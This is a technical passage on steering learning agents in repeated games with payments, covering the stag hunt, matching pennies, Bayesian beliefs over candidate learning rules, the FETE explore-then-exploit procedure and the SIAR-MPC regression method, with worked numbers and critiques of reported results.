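An agent's log odds of hunting have to rise from ln(0.3/0.7) = −0.85 to ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20, an increase of 3.04. Each update adds 0.01 times the advantage of hunting over gathering, so 500 updates add 5 times the average advantage, which therefore has to be 3.04/5, or about 0.61.

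When both agents hunt with probability x, the game itself gives hunting an advantage of 3x − 2, so the payment for hunting is 2.61 − 3x. The payment starts at 1.71, falls to 1.11 when the agents hunt half the time, and is still 0.61 at the threshold. When x reaches about 0.87, after about 451 steps, the game provides the whole advantage and the designer can stop paying. Beyond that point the formula turns negative, which means paying a few hundredths for gathering so that the agents stop at exactly 0.9. Without that payment, they finish at 0.902.

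The total cost for both agents is about 346. The largest payment is far below the theorem's cap, which is 10.9 for rewards of up to 5.

Once past the threshold of 2/3, the agents should continue toward hunting without payments, but they move very slowly at first because the advantage of hunting is almost zero there. If the designer stops paying at step 253, the first step past the threshold, both agents still hunt with probability 0.667 at step 500. Stopping when the probability reaches 0.7 saves about 60 compared with the full plan, but the agents reach only 0.79 by the deadline and need about 665 steps to get to 0.9.

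A faster start works much better. If the designer pays 10 for hunting from the beginning and stops once the agents pass 0.7, this takes 18 steps.

| Plan | Probability of hunting at step 500 | Total welfare at step 500 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady advantage of 0.61 | 0.90 | 8.9 | 346 |
| Steady advantage, stop at 0.7 | 0.79 | 7.7 | 286 |
| Pay 10 for hunting, stop at 0.7 | 0.95 | 9.4 | 175 |

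The fast plan costs half as much as the steady one and gets a better result. Below the threshold, part of every payment only offsets the agents' incentive to gather, and a slow designer pays that part for many more steps. Above the threshold, the agents improve without payments, so a designer with time to spare should stop paying them.

Paying only hunters who hunt alone would not make any of these plans cheaper, because natural policy gradient updates and the designer's cost both depend on the expected payment for each action. For example, the designer could produce an initial advantage of 0.61 by paying 1.71 for every hunt or 2.44 for every lone hunt, at the same average cost.

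At the extreme, the designer could pay about 306 for hunting in a single step, which would move both agents from 0.3 to 0.9 at an expected cost of about 183. This follows from the theorem, but it assumes that the agents respond to a payment sixty times the best payoff in the game exactly as they respond to small ones. A designer who has only seen them react to ordinary rewards has little reason to believe they would.

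### Noisy learners and other learning rules

Real agents usually estimate their advantages from experience, so Huang and colleagues allow for errors under two conditions. First, the inner product of the estimated and true advantages must on average be at least λ_min times the squared norm of the true advantages, which means the estimates point in roughly the right direction. Second, the norm of the estimates must never exceed λ_max times the norm of the true advantages. Within these limits, the estimates can be random and even biased.

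Because noise can push the agents off course, the designer corrects them at each step by making the advantages proportional to log(π̃ / πₜ), which compares the target with the current policy instead of the starting one. The payments shrink as the agents approach the target. At the pace used in the proof, the expected squared distance to the target in log-probabilities shrinks by a factor of at least 1 − λ_min²/λ_max² per step, so the number of steps needed grows only with the logarithm of the desired accuracy.

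That pace can require very large payments. If λ_min = 0.5 and λ_max = 1, the squared distance falls by at least a quarter per step, so about 32 steps reduce it ten-thousandfold. But in the stag hunt above, the first step would need to give hunting an advantage of 152. The theorem's cap on payments also has to cover the worst possible run of errors, and over those 32 steps it exceeds 100 million. Huang and colleagues note that payments will very probably stay far below this cap. The designer can also go more slowly. With a first advantage of 3.04, the same argument guarantees that the expected squared distance falls by about 1 percent per step, leaving less than 1 percent of it after 500 steps.

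The limit on the size of the estimates requires the agent to estimate an advantage of exactly zero when two actions are truly equally good. An agent that judges its actions from a few rounds of play will usually see some difference between two such actions by chance, so the theorem doesn't cover that agent. The designer may still be able to bring it close to the target, but the remaining error may not shrink to zero.

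The results also hold for policy mirror descent, a family of learning rules that includes natural policy gradient. The agent keeps a score for each action in each state, adds α times the estimated advantage to the score, and converts the scores into probabilities. The conversion comes from a strongly convex function, so a small change in the scores causes only a small change in the policy. Using negative entropy as this function gives natural policy gradient, and using half the squared length gives gradient ascent, which moves the probabilities directly. For every rule in the family, the designer sets the advantages in proportion to the difference between the target scores and the agent's scores. For natural policy gradient, this difference is the log ratio.

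The payments depend heavily on which learning rule in the family the agents use. Under gradient ascent, each update raises the probability of hunting by α/2 times the advantage, so going from 0.3 to 0.9 in 500 steps takes an advantage of only 0.24. The first payment falls from 1.71 to 1.34. With the same advantage, agents using natural policy gradient would reach only 0.59 by step 500. That is below the threshold, so they would return to gathering once the payments ended.

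### Training a steering strategy

The formula applies to one family of learning rules and makes no attempt to find the cheapest payments. For other rules, or to save money, the designer can train a steering strategy by reinforcement learning. Huang and colleagues look for the strategy that maximises

E[β · η(π at the end) − Σₜ costₜ],

where η is the goal function and β is the weight on the goal. The weight works like an exchange rate: the designer will spend up to β to raise the final score by one. In the stag hunt table above, keeping up the steady payments instead of stopping at 0.7 costs another 60 and raises total welfare by 1.14. It is worth doing only if β is above about 52. The fast plan beats both at any β.

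For a known learning rule, Huang and colleagues prove that an exact solution is Pareto optimal in gap and cost, so no other strategy can improve one without worsening the other. This rules out waste such as adding the same bonus to every action, which costs money but has no effect on natural policy gradient. They also show that if some strategy achieves a steering gap of ε, the solution has a gap of at most ε + ε′ when β is at least UNHT/ε′, where N is the number of agents. The numerator is the most the designer could spend. In the stag hunt with a cap of 10 and 500 steps, that is 10,000, so a guarantee with ε′ = 0.01 needs a β of one million. The experiments use values between 10 and 100, so the theorem doesn't guarantee the small gaps observed in them.

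Training uses only simulated agents. In each round, the program starts the agents from a policy, uses the current strategy to set payments for T steps, and records the costs and the final score. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the strategy. Huang and colleagues use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm that limits how much the strategy can change in each update, though others would also work.

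In the stag hunt experiment, the agents follow natural policy gradient with exact advantages, a learning rate of 0.01 and a horizon of 500 steps. The strategy is a two-layer neural network with 256 hidden units. It takes the agents' log-odds and the time remaining, and returns four payments between 0 and 10, one for each action of each agent, so an agent's payment depends only on what that agent does. The goal is total welfare minus its maximum of 10, and β is 25 in the main experiment. During training, each run starts from a random policy so that the strategy learns to handle new starting points. Training took less than five hours on ordinary processors.

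If the goal reward came only at the end, the strategy would get one signal of success after 500 choices of payments, and training could fail. Huang and colleagues therefore add β times the goal function at every step, and do much the same in their later grid-world experiment. This makes learning easier but changes the objective. With β at 25, each step the agents spend gathering reduces the total goal reward by 150, while payments to the two agents can total at most 20 per step. The new objective therefore strongly favors large payments at the start, even when the deadline is far away. The proof of Pareto optimality for the original objective doesn't carry over to this one.

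### What the experiments found

In the stag hunt, the trained strategy moves the agents to mutual hunting, even from starting points that would otherwise lead to gathering. Huang and colleagues also compared β values of 10, 25 and 100, averaging over 25 starting points in which each agent hunts with probability 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9. A larger β generally gave a smaller gap and a higher cost, but the gaps were only a few thousandths on a welfare scale that runs up to 10.

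The reported costs of around ten are harder to explain. At a learning rate of 0.01 and a cap of 10, just moving two agents from 0.3 past the threshold costs about 150, and starting from 0.1 costs more. Costs near ten would fit a learning rate close to 1, because a faster learner needs proportionally fewer paid steps. The same paper uses similar rates in another stag hunt experiment. The direction of the trade-off is plausible whichever learning rate was used, but the reported costs are not a reliable basis for budgeting for slow learners.

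The second experiment uses matching pennies, in which two players each choose heads or tails, and one wins 1 from the other if the choices match and loses 1 if they differ. In the only Nash equilibrium, both choose heads half the time. Unsteered agents circle this equilibrium without reaching it, and the goal is to minimise their distance from it. The agents use natural policy gradient with a learning rate of 10, and Huang and colleagues kept the rest of the set-up from the stag hunt. The trained strategy brought the agents to within roughly 0.01 of the equilibrium. A larger β again reduced the gap but increased the total payments.

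The strategy reached a mixed equilibrium without giving the agents advice, because the designer sees their policies and can predict each update exactly. Zhang, Farina and colleagues need advice for such targets because they know only that the agents have low regret. For example, if both players choose heads with probability 0.7, the designer can bring both to 0.5 in one step by paying the player who wants a match 0.88 for tails and the other player 0.72 for heads. The expected total payment is about 0.77.

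This kind of target requires precise payments. In the stag hunt, paying slightly too much only makes the agents hunt sooner. In matching pennies, an error of 0.01 in one payment moves that player's probability to about 0.475 or 0.525. Because the learning rate is so high, small deviations from the equilibrium then grow about tenfold with every unpaid update. Within two or three updates of the last payment, the agents would lose the accuracy that the strategy had achieved.

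## Steering when the learning rule is one of a few candidates

A designer who does not know the agents' learning rule may still be able to list the candidates. Huang and colleagues assume that the true rule is among them and that the designer can practise on a simulator of each one before the single run with the real agents.

### Why payments must depend on history

When the designer knows the learning rule, the current policies and the number of steps left are enough to choose the next payment, but they are not enough when there are two or more candidate rules. Suppose both stag hunters currently hunt with probability 0.5 and follow natural policy gradient with a learning rate of either 0.7 or 1.0. To bring them to the threshold of 2/3 in one step, the designer must raise their log-odds of hunting by 0.69. At a learning rate of 1.0, this requires hunting to have an advantage of 0.69. Its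 advantage without payments is −0.5, so the designer has to pay 1.19 for hunting. At a learning rate of 0.7, the payment has to be 1.49.

The policies look the same in both cases, so a strategy based only on current policies has to offer the same payment in both. Paying 1.49 wastes money on the fast learners. Paying 1.19 brings the slow learners only to 0.62, and they drift back toward gathering when the payments stop. The earlier steps can be used to distinguish the two cases, because any given payment will have moved the slow learners less. Huang and colleagues therefore let the steering strategy depend on the full history of the run, including all past policies and payments.

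### The averaged objective

Let m be the number of candidates and ψ a history-dependent steering strategy. Huang and colleagues look for the strategy that maximises

(1/m) Σ_f E_{ψ,f}[β · η(π at the end) − Σₜ costₜ].

The sum runs over the candidates f, and E_{ψ,f} is the average over runs in which the designer uses ψ and the agents follow f. As before, η is the goal function and β is its weight. With a single candidate, this is the objective for a known learning rule. In their slides, Huang and colleagues rewrite the average over candidates as the expected result when a candidate is drawn uniformly at random. A designer who thinks some candidates are more likely could weight them unequally.

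The designer in effect trains a learning procedure in advance, then runs it once without retraining. The payments still adapt during the real run, because the payment at step 200 depends on how the agents responded to the first 199. The objective also covers when to experiment, because an early payment that helps tell the candidates apart raises the score whenever the information is worth more later than the payment costs.

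### A small gap under every candidate

The designer needs good results under the true rule, but the objective only rewards a good average. Huang and colleagues prove that a large enough β closes this difference. Suppose some strategy ψ′ has a steering gap of at most ε/m under every candidate, and

β ≥ UNHTm / ε′,

which is m times the value needed for a known rule. The optimal strategy ψ* then has a gap of at most ε + ε′ under every candidate. The proof has four steps:

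1. The best possible goal value is a constant, so maximising the objective is the same as minimising β times the average gap plus the average cost. This total is no larger for ψ* than for ψ′.
2. For ψ′, the total is at most βε/m + UNHT, because UNHT is the most that any strategy can spend. For ψ*, the cost is at least zero, so β times its average gap is also at most βε/m + UNHT.
3. Dividing by β shows that the average gap of ψ* is at most ε/m + UNHT/β. With β as large as required, this is at most (ε + ε′)/m.
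4. No gap is negative, so the gap under any one candidate is at most the sum of all m gaps, which is at most ε + ε′.

The number of candidates appears in both conditions because of the last step. The average can be good even when one result is bad, so the designer has to make the average m times smaller than the gap it will accept. With unequal weights, the same argument works if m is replaced by 1 divided by the smallest weight. If one of two candidates had a weight of 1 percent, β would therefore have to be fifty times as large as with equal weights.

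The proof also assumes that ψ′ exists. With two candidates and ε = 0.01, some strategy must achieve a gap of 0.005 under both, which usually requires telling them apart in time.

### Pareto optimality of strategies

Huang and colleagues also prove that ψ* is Pareto optimal among steering strategies, meaning that no other strategy has a gap and a cost at least as low under every candidate and a lower gap or cost under at least one. Such a strategy would score at least as high as ψ* under every candidate and higher under at least one, so its average score would be higher, which contradicts the choice of ψ*. The argument works for any positive β.

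Pareto optimality of a steering strategy is judged by the designer's gap and cost under each candidate, so two candidates give four numbers to compare. The agents' payoffs, which determine whether an outcome in the game is Pareto optimal, matter here only if the goal function includes them.

In the stag hunt, never paying the agents is a Pareto-optimal strategy. It costs nothing under any candidate learning rule, and any strategy that offers payments costs something, at least while the agents play every action with positive probability. However, it leaves most pairs of agents at mutual gathering, which is not a Pareto-optimal outcome. A designer can also reach mutual hunting with a strategy that isn't Pareto-optimal, by paying more than necessary. To be sure that the agents end up near the target, the designer needs a large β as well as a Pareto-optimal strategy.

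### How large β has to be

The stag hunt again has a cap of 10, two agents, one game step and 500 learning steps. With two candidates and a tolerance ε′ of 0.01, the sufficient value is

β = (10 × 2 × 1 × 500 × 2) / 0.01 = 2,000,000.

Huang and colleagues trained with values between 20 and 70. At 70, the theorem guarantees only that the gap is at most ε + 286. The gap in this game can never exceed 6, so the guarantee rules nothing out.

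The two figures are not quite on the same scale, because training again rewards the goal at every step. Even if we count all 501 of these rewards, a β of 70 gives the goal a total weight of about 35,000.

Much of the difference comes from the second step of the proof, which allows for the possibility that ψ′ pays both agents the full cap in every step. If the designer knows that a good enough strategy costs at most 11 on average, it can replace 10,000 with 11, and a β of 2,200 is enough. That is still well above 70, so here too the theorem does not explain the small gaps in the experiment.

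### The average and the worst case

With a moderate β, a strategy that fails under one candidate can still score best on the averaged objective. Suppose a careful strategy costs 20 and leaves no gap under either of two candidates, while a cheap one costs 5 but leaves a gap of 1 under the second candidate. If β is 25, the cheap strategy loses 5 under the first candidate and 30 under the second. Its average loss is 17.5, so it scores better than the careful strategy, which loses 20 under both. The careful strategy scores better only if β is above 30.

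Brice, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives*, give this kind of hidden failure as a reason to maximise the worst result over the candidates instead. With that objective, the designer would choose the careful strategy in the example, since its worst loss is 20 and the other's is 30. The designer also wouldn't have to choose weights for the candidates when there is no good basis for them.

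The worst-case objective can require the designer to randomise. In an example from Brice and colleagues, each of two possible environments has its own best action. Tossing a coin between these two actions guarantees an expected payoff of 0.5, but tossing a coin between two other actions, neither of which is best in either environment, guarantees 0.75. They prove that with n environments, the decision-maker never has to mix more than n deterministic policies. With two candidate learning rules, a steering designer working on a finite version of the problem could therefore prepare two strategies and pick one at random before the run. The averaged objective doesn't require randomising, because some deterministic strategy always does as well as any random one.

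### From histories to beliefs

A strategy that depends on the whole record is hard to compute directly. Even with only ten possible outcomes per step, there would be 10⁵⁰⁰ possible records after 500 steps. Huang and colleagues avoid this problem by treating steering as a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the decision-maker sees only part of the state. Here the state consists of the agents' current policies and their learning rule. The designer sees only the policies, and the rule does not change during the run.

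The designer can replace the record with a belief, which gives the probability of each candidate in light of everything seen so far. Nothing is lost by this, because the agents are Markovian. Under any given candidate, the next policies depend only on the current policies and rewards, so the past matters only for what it reveals about which candidate is true. After each step, the designer updates its belief by Bayes' rule:

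bₜ₊₁(f) = bₜ(f) · f(πₜ₊₁ | πₜ, r + uₜ) / Σ_g bₜ(g) · g(πₜ₊₁ | πₜ, r + uₜ).

Here bₜ(f) is the probability of candidate f before the update, and f(πₜ₊₁ | πₜ, r + uₜ) is the probability, or probability density, that f assigns to the policies the designer has just seen. The denominator makes the new beliefs add up to one.

The designer then faces an ordinary Markov decision process whose state consists of the current policies and the belief. With m candidates, the belief adds m − 1 numbers to the state, because the probabilities add up to one, so the method suits short lists of candidates.

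In principle, the best strategy for the new problem is also the best history-dependent strategy for the original one, but it can be difficult to find. *Horizon-Free and Variance-Dependent Reinforcement Learning for Latent Markov Decision Processes* (2022) considers the general problem of acting when one of several known models is true and the decision-maker can't see which. It notes that the best policy can be PSPACE-hard to find and can take exponential space to store.

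Approximate solutions can also lose the benefit of using history. In experiments in *Solving Multi-Model MDPs by Coordinate Ascent and Dynamic Programming* (2024), the leading algorithms for history-dependent policies produced worse policies than a new method that used only the current state. A designer should therefore compare a trained belief-based strategy with simpler ones before relying on it.

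### One update of the belief

In Huang and colleagues' experiment, the agents follow natural policy gradient with a learning rate drawn at each step from a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.3. Negative draws are set to zero. The two candidate learning rules differ only in the mean of this distribution, which is either 0.7 or 1.0.

Suppose the designer initially gives each candidate a probability of 0.5. Both agents hunt with probability 0.3, and the designer pays 2 for hunting. The advantage of hunting over gathering is 2 + 3 × 0.3 − 2 = 0.9. After the update, both agents hunt with probability 0.513. Their log-odds of hunting rise by 0.9, from −0.85 to 0.05, so the learning rate for this step is 1.0.

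The candidate with mean 1.0 gives this learning rate a density of 1.33. The candidate with mean 0.7 gives it 0.81, because 1.0 is one standard deviation from 0.7. The new probability of the first candidate is 1.33 / (1.33 + 0.81), or about 0.62. A second learning rate of 1.0 would raise it to 0.73. A learning rate of 0.85, halfway between the two means, would leave the belief unchanged.

One step gives little evidence about which candidate is true because the noise is as large as the difference between the means. On average, each observation multiplies the odds in favour of the true candidate by about 1.65. After ten observations, the typical odds are about 150 to 1, but the belief still has roughly a 6 percent chance of favouring the wrong candidate. If the learning rates were fixed at 0.7 and 1.0, a single informative step would identify the true candidate.

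### The training loop

Huang and colleagues train the belief-based strategy by repeating the following steps:

1. The program picks one of the candidates at random, with equal probability, and sets the agents' starting policies.
2. At each learning step, it computes the belief from the record of the simulated run, without using its knowledge of which candidate it picked.
3. It feeds the current policies and the belief into the strategy, which returns the payments.
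4. The simulator of the chosen candidate produces the agents' next policies.
5. After T steps, the program scores the run and adjusts the strategy in the same way as for a known rule.

The strategy never receives the candidate's identity as an input, so it can score well only by responding to the evidence in the belief. After training, the designer follows steps 2 and 3 with the real agents instead of the simulator.

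### The two-candidate experiment

For comparison, Huang and colleagues first trained a separate strategy for each candidate, assuming it was the agents' actual learning rule. For each one, they tried values of β from 10 to 100 in steps of ten and kept the lowest that brought the steering gap to 0.01 or less from almost all of 25 starting points. This was 70 for the slower learners and 20 for the faster ones. They then tested these two strategies and the belief-based one under each candidate, averaging over the same 25 starting points and five training runs. In the table, success is the proportion of cases with a gap of at most 0.01, and the margins are 95 percent confidence intervals.

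| Strategy | Success, mean 0.7 | Cost, mean 0.7 | Success, mean 1.0 | Cost, mean 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for mean 0.7 | 0.99 ± 0.01 | 10.6 ± 0.3 | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 8.2 ± 0.2 |
| Trained for mean 1.0 | 0.13 ± 0.02 | 7.6 ± 0.2 | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 5.6 ± 0.2 |
| Belief-based | 0.87 ± 0.05 | 10.5 ± 0.4 | 0.99 ± 0.01 | 6.1 ± 0.3 |

A designer who wrongly assumes that the agents learn slowly still succeeds, but spends 8.2 instead of 5.6, or 46 percent more. Wrongly assuming that they learn fast is worse, because steering then succeeds in only 13 percent of cases. The belief-based strategy largely avoids both problems. It costs only 9 percent more with fast learners than the strategy made for them, and it succeeds in 87 percent of cases with slow learners.

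The success rate was 0.13, but some of the other 87 percent of cases probably missed the standard only narrowly, rather than ending in mutual gathering. A gap of 0.01 is a strict standard, since each agent has to hunt more than 99.9 percent of the time to meet it. Without any payments, slow and steady learners would reach mutual hunting from 6 of the 25 starting points, or 24 percent, which is more often than the steering strategy met the standard. The table counts a gap of 0.02 and a gap of 6 as the same failure, so it is hard to say how much harm the wrong strategy did.

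The results also support simply preparing for the slow learners, a strategy that succeeds in at least 99 percent of cases under both candidates. If the candidates are equally likely, it costs 9.4 on average, compared with 8.3 for the belief-based strategy. A designer who cares most about the worst case, as Huang and colleagues say they do, might well pay the extra 1.1 for more reliable results. The savings from the belief-based strategy would matter more if payments were large or the candidates differed more in speed.

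Overpaying is safe in the stag hunt, but not in games where the agents can overshoot the target, such as matching pennies. Suppose a player in matching pennies chooses heads with probability 0.7, the designer wants to bring this to 0.5 in one step, and the learning rate is either 7 or 10. A payment planned for a rate of 7 brings the probability down to 0.41 if the true rate is 10, and a payment planned for 10 brings it down only to 0.56 if the true rate is 7. Since either plan can miss the target, the designer gains much more from learning which candidate is true than in the stag hunt.

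Training the belief-based strategy was also difficult. Huang and colleagues set β at each step to the average of 70 and 20, weighted by the current belief, so it started at 45 and moved toward one of the two values as evidence came in. They found the training unstable, possibly because the two values are so far apart, so they tracked the steering gap, saved the strategy whenever the gap improved, and evaluated the best version. The agents' fast learning may have added to the difficulty. At a learning rate of 0.7, a single payment of 10 for hunting can move two agents from 0.1 to 0.97, so the designer can spend most of its money before the belief is reliable.

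The designer in this experiment also observed a sample of the learning rate at every step, whatever it paid. A designer who sees only policies has to work out the learning rate from how far the agents move, and some payments make that impossible. If both agents hunt with probability 0.3 and the designer pays 1.1 for hunting, the two actions are equally good and the agents stay at 0.3 under either candidate. The designer would spend 0.66 on that step without learning anything about the rule.

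## Identifying the learning rule first when there are many candidates

The designer's belief over two candidate learning rules adds one number to the inputs of a steering strategy. If each of ten agents can be one of three types, the group has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible learning rules, and the belief adds 59,048 numbers. The designer can still update the belief by Bayes' rule, but reinforcement learning has to learn how the payments should depend on all of these numbers. Training also draws one candidate per simulated run, so 59,049 runs would include each candidate only once on average.

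Huang and colleagues therefore stop looking for the best strategy when the list of candidate rules is long. Their designer spends the first part of the run finding out which rule the agents follow, then steers for the rest of the run as if the answer were certain. Canyakmaz and colleagues split the run in the same way, but they fit a model of the agents to a few observations, so they don't need a list.

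### First explore, then exploit

The procedure of Huang and colleagues goes by the name First-Explore-Then-Exploit (FETE). The designer chooses a number of probing steps T̃, smaller than the total T, and proceeds as follows:

1. It trains a probing strategy on the simulators. The strategy scores 1 if the estimate in step 3 names the candidate that produced the simulated run, and 0 otherwise.
2. It uses the probing strategy on the real agents for T̃ steps and records their policies and the payments.
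3. It picks the candidate f that makes the record most likely, which is the one with the largest Σₜ log f(πₜ₊₁ | πₜ, r + uₜ).
4. It trains a steering strategy for that candidate, starting from the policies the agents have now reached, and uses it for the remaining T − T̃ steps.

In step 3, the designer uses maximum likelihood estimation to choose one candidate and discards the rest. If all candidates start out equally likely, the chosen candidate is also the one with the highest belief. The designer then faces the simpler problem of a known rule, in which the payments depend only on the current policies and the time left. Only the probing strategy may have to depend on the history, which is at most T̃ steps long.

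With this simplification, FETE lacks the averaged objective's guarantee of Pareto optimality. The probing score includes neither the payments nor progress toward the goal, so the probing strategy can make large payments and leave the agents far from the target. The designer also doesn't revise a wrong estimate, although every later step supplies more evidence. It can't prepare a separate strategy for each of 59,049 rules in advance, so it trains the one it needs after the probing ends. Training for the ten-agent experiment below took up to ten hours. Simulated agents can wait that long, but people and firms would keep learning during the training.

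### When probing can find the true rule

Huang and colleagues call a candidate class (δ, T̃)-identifiable if some probing strategy gives the right estimate with probability at least 1 − δ after T̃ steps, whichever candidate is true. FETE trains its probing strategy on the average over the m candidates, so to guarantee a failure rate of at most δ for each candidate, the average failure rate must be at most δ/m. The same factor of m applies to the steering gap in the averaged objective. If the class is (δ/m, T̃)-identifiable, some probing strategy achieves the required average.

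Whether a class is identifiable depends on how different the candidates' predictions are. A convenient measure is the squared Hellinger distance between two probability distributions p and q,

H²(p, q) = 1 − ∫ √(p(x) q(x)) dx,

which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap. Suppose that at every joint policy the designer has some payment under which any two candidates' predictions for the next policy are at least ζ apart by this measure. Huang and colleagues prove that the number of probing steps needed is then at most proportional to (1/ζ) log(m/δ).

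This follows from a likelihood-ratio argument. For a wrong candidate, let R be the probability it gives to the record divided by the probability the true candidate gives to it. The designer can choose the wrong candidate only if R is at least 1. Each probing step multiplies the expected value of √R by 1 − H², which is at most 1 − ζ, so after T̃ steps the expected value is at most exp(−ζT̃). By Markov's inequality, the probability that R is at least 1 is also at most exp(−ζT̃). There are fewer than m wrong candidates, so the probability of choosing any of them is below m · exp(−ζT̃), which is at most δ once T̃ is at least ln(m/δ)/ζ.

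The two groups of stag hunters from the last section have learning rates with means of 0.7 and 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.3. For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ, the squared Hellinger distance is 1 − exp(−(μ₁ − μ₂)²/8σ²). For these groups it is 1 − exp(−1/8), or about 0.12, if we ignore the rare negative draws. The designer then needs at most ln(200)/0.12, or about 45, steps for 99 percent confidence. The published proof has a constant four times as large, which gives a looser bound of 182 steps. An exact calculation for these two distributions gives 22 steps.

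The distance is this large only if the payments make one action better than the other, because neither candidate learning rule changes the policies when the actions are equally good.

The bound grows only with the logarithm of m, so for the same ζ and the same confidence, the bound for 59,049 candidates is only about three times the bound for two. But ζ is set by the closest pair of candidates, and longer lists tend to have closer pairs. If the designer adds means of 0.8 and 0.9 to the list, neighbouring candidates are only 0.1 apart, ζ falls to about 0.014, and the bound rises from 45 steps to 434, which is most of a 500-step run. Identifiability requires finding the exact candidate, which is often more than the designer needs. In the stag hunt, for example, mistaking 0.8 for 0.9 would do little harm.

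For infinite classes, Huang and colleagues suggest using a finite set of representatives, chosen so that every rule's predictions are within ε₀ of some representative's in total variation (the largest difference in the probability that two rules give to any event). This adds an error of up to T · ε₀ times the maximum score to the steering gap. In a run of 500 steps, keeping that error to 1 percent of the maximum requires an ε₀ of 0.00002. The method also works only for noisy rules. Two deterministic rules with learning rates of 0.700 and 0.701 predict different policies with certainty, so their total variation distance is 1, and no finite set can represent a continuous range of such rates.

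### Enough time to identify and to steer

After identifying the rule, a strategy still has to reach the target in the remaining steps. Huang and colleagues prove that a strategy with a gap of at most ε exists if two conditions hold for some T̃. First, T̃ probing steps are enough to identify the rule with a failure probability of at most ε/(2η_max), where η_max is the highest possible score. Second, from any policies the agents may have reached by then, some strategy achieves a gap of at most ε/2 in the remaining steps. In the proof, a correct estimate contributes at most ε/2 to the gap. A wrong one leaves a gap of at most η_max, but its low probability limits its contribution to another ε/2.

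In the stag hunt, total welfare ranges from 4 to 10, so we can subtract 4 and set η_max to 6. For a gap of 0.01, the probability of misidentifying the rule must be at most 0.0008. With two candidates, achieving this takes 67 of the 500 steps by the short argument above, or 266 by the published constant.

The second condition is harder to check because it covers every policy that probing might produce. The results on known learning rules make the condition plausible for natural policy gradient if the cap on payments is high enough. With a tight cap, careless probing can push the agents so close to gathering with certainty that the designer can't bring them back in time. For a player who steers through its own moves instead of payments, *A Controllability Perspective on Steering Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Learners in Games* maps which policies are within reach from three random starting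 points in a modified rock-paper-scissors game, under replicator dynamics and under a second learning rule.

### Agents that slow down when the pay is good

Huang and colleagues tested FETE on ten agents that each choose between actions A and B. Each agent starts by choosing A with probability 1/3. The game itself pays nothing, so the agents respond only to the designer's payments, which can be at most 1. The designer benefits only when all ten choose A.

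Some of the agents are "avaricious", meaning that they learn more slowly when the designer pays them well. They then take longer to reach the target and may collect more money on the way. Each agent draws its learning rate at every step from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5 and a mean of

1.5 − b · max(0, v − λ).

Here v is the agent's expected payment, λ is the level above which it slows down, and b controls how sharply it does so. Negative draws count as zero. λ can be 0.25, 0.75 or infinite, and an agent with infinite λ is an ordinary agent. b starts at 1 and rises to 10, apparently once the agent chooses A more than half the time (the paper prints the same condition for both values).

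With these agents, a higher payment can slow learning. Suppose an agent has a threshold of 0.75 and already chooses A with probability 0.9. If the designer pays 1 for A, the expected payment is 0.9, which is above the threshold. The mean of the distribution then falls to zero, the average learning rate is only about 0.2, and the agent's log-odds of choosing A rise by about 0.2 per step. If the designer pays 0.8, the expected payment is 0.72, which is below the threshold, so the agent learns at its full rate of 1.5 and its log-odds rise by 1.2 per step. An ordinary agent would learn faster with the higher payment, so the designer has to know which kind of agent it has.

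Random payments are a slow way to detect a threshold. An agent with a threshold of 0.75 behaves like an ordinary one until its expected payment exceeds 0.75. If the designer draws the payments for A and B independently between 0 and 1, only about 14 percent of draws give an expected payment above 0.75 at the starting policy. Those draws lower the mean learning rate by 0.08 on average, and the noise is six times that size.

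The trained probing strategy identified the agents' types with nearly 100 percent accuracy after about 30 steps, whereas random payments took more than 300. This accuracy is per agent, so a designer who is right about each agent 99 percent of the time is right about all ten only 90 percent of the time. Instead of using the score of 1 or 0 described above, Huang and colleagues trained the strategy by rewarding it for the probability that the designer's belief gave to each agent's true type, because this carries more information.

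They then ran the whole procedure, with 30 steps of probing and 470 of steering, on three groups of ten agents: all with a threshold of 0.75, all ordinary, and five of each. No group included an agent with a threshold of 0.25. FETE's gap and cost were close to those of a designer who knew the types from the start, and its gaps were clearly smaller than those of the same procedure with 30 steps of random probing.

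The plot divides the gaps by the number of agents, which makes them look smaller than they are. Its scale is marked up to 0.04. The designer's score is the probability that all ten agents choose A, so a plotted gap of 0.04 would mean that at least one agent fails to choose A 40 percent of the time, as when each chooses A with probability 0.95. The costs are also difficult to interpret. Their scale is marked up to 50, but paying ten agents more than 0.75 each in all 30 probing steps would cost more than 225. Either the costs are per agent or the probing strategy pays each agent that much in only a few steps.

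This test was easier than the number of candidates suggests. The agents' types are independent, so the designer can keep a separate belief about each agent, which takes 20 numbers instead of 59,048. A strategy based on beliefs might therefore have worked with this many candidates too. As in the two-candidate experiment, the designer also observed a sample of every agent's learning rate at each step.

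If b rises to 10 as described, a four-step probe designed by hand could be faster than the trained one. The first two steps would pay 1 for A, which would bring nearly all the agents above one half. The third would pay 0.7 for both actions, which would stop the agents with a threshold of 0.25, and the fourth would pay 1 for both, which would stop those with a threshold of 0.75 as well. But equal payments give the agents no reason to change their policies, so a designer who saw only policies would learn nothing from the last two steps.

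### Fitting a model without a list

Canyakmaz and colleagues call their method Side Information Assisted Regression with Model Predictive Control, or SIAR-MPC. It applies to one-shot games with known payoffs, played over and over while the agents learn in continuous time. The designer doesn't know the rule that turns the current policies x and payments u into the agents' velocities ẋ, the rates at which their probabilities change. It offers small random payments for a short time, records a handful of samples of x, u and ẋ, and looks for polynomials p that minimise

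Σₖ ‖p(xₖ, uₖ) − ẋₖ‖².

With four or five samples, many polynomials fit perfectly and most of them predict badly. The designer therefore considers only polynomials that meet two constraints, whatever the policies and payments:

- **Policies stay valid.** An agent's probabilities must always add up to one, so their rates of change must add up to zero. An action with probability zero can't become less likely.
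- **Agents move toward higher payoff.** If an agent's policy changes, the change must not lower its expected payoff against what the others are currently doing. Game theorists call this positive correlation.

Both constraints require certain polynomials to be non-negative over a whole region, which is hard to check directly. The designer instead looks for a sum-of-squares certificate, a way of writing the polynomial that makes it clear that it is non-negative there. For example, 1 − x² equals (1 − x)² + 2 · x(1 − x). The first term is a square, and the second is non-negative for x between 0 and 1, so their sum is non-negative on that interval. Finding such certificates up to a given degree is a semidefinite program, a type of optimisation problem that standard software solves efficiently.

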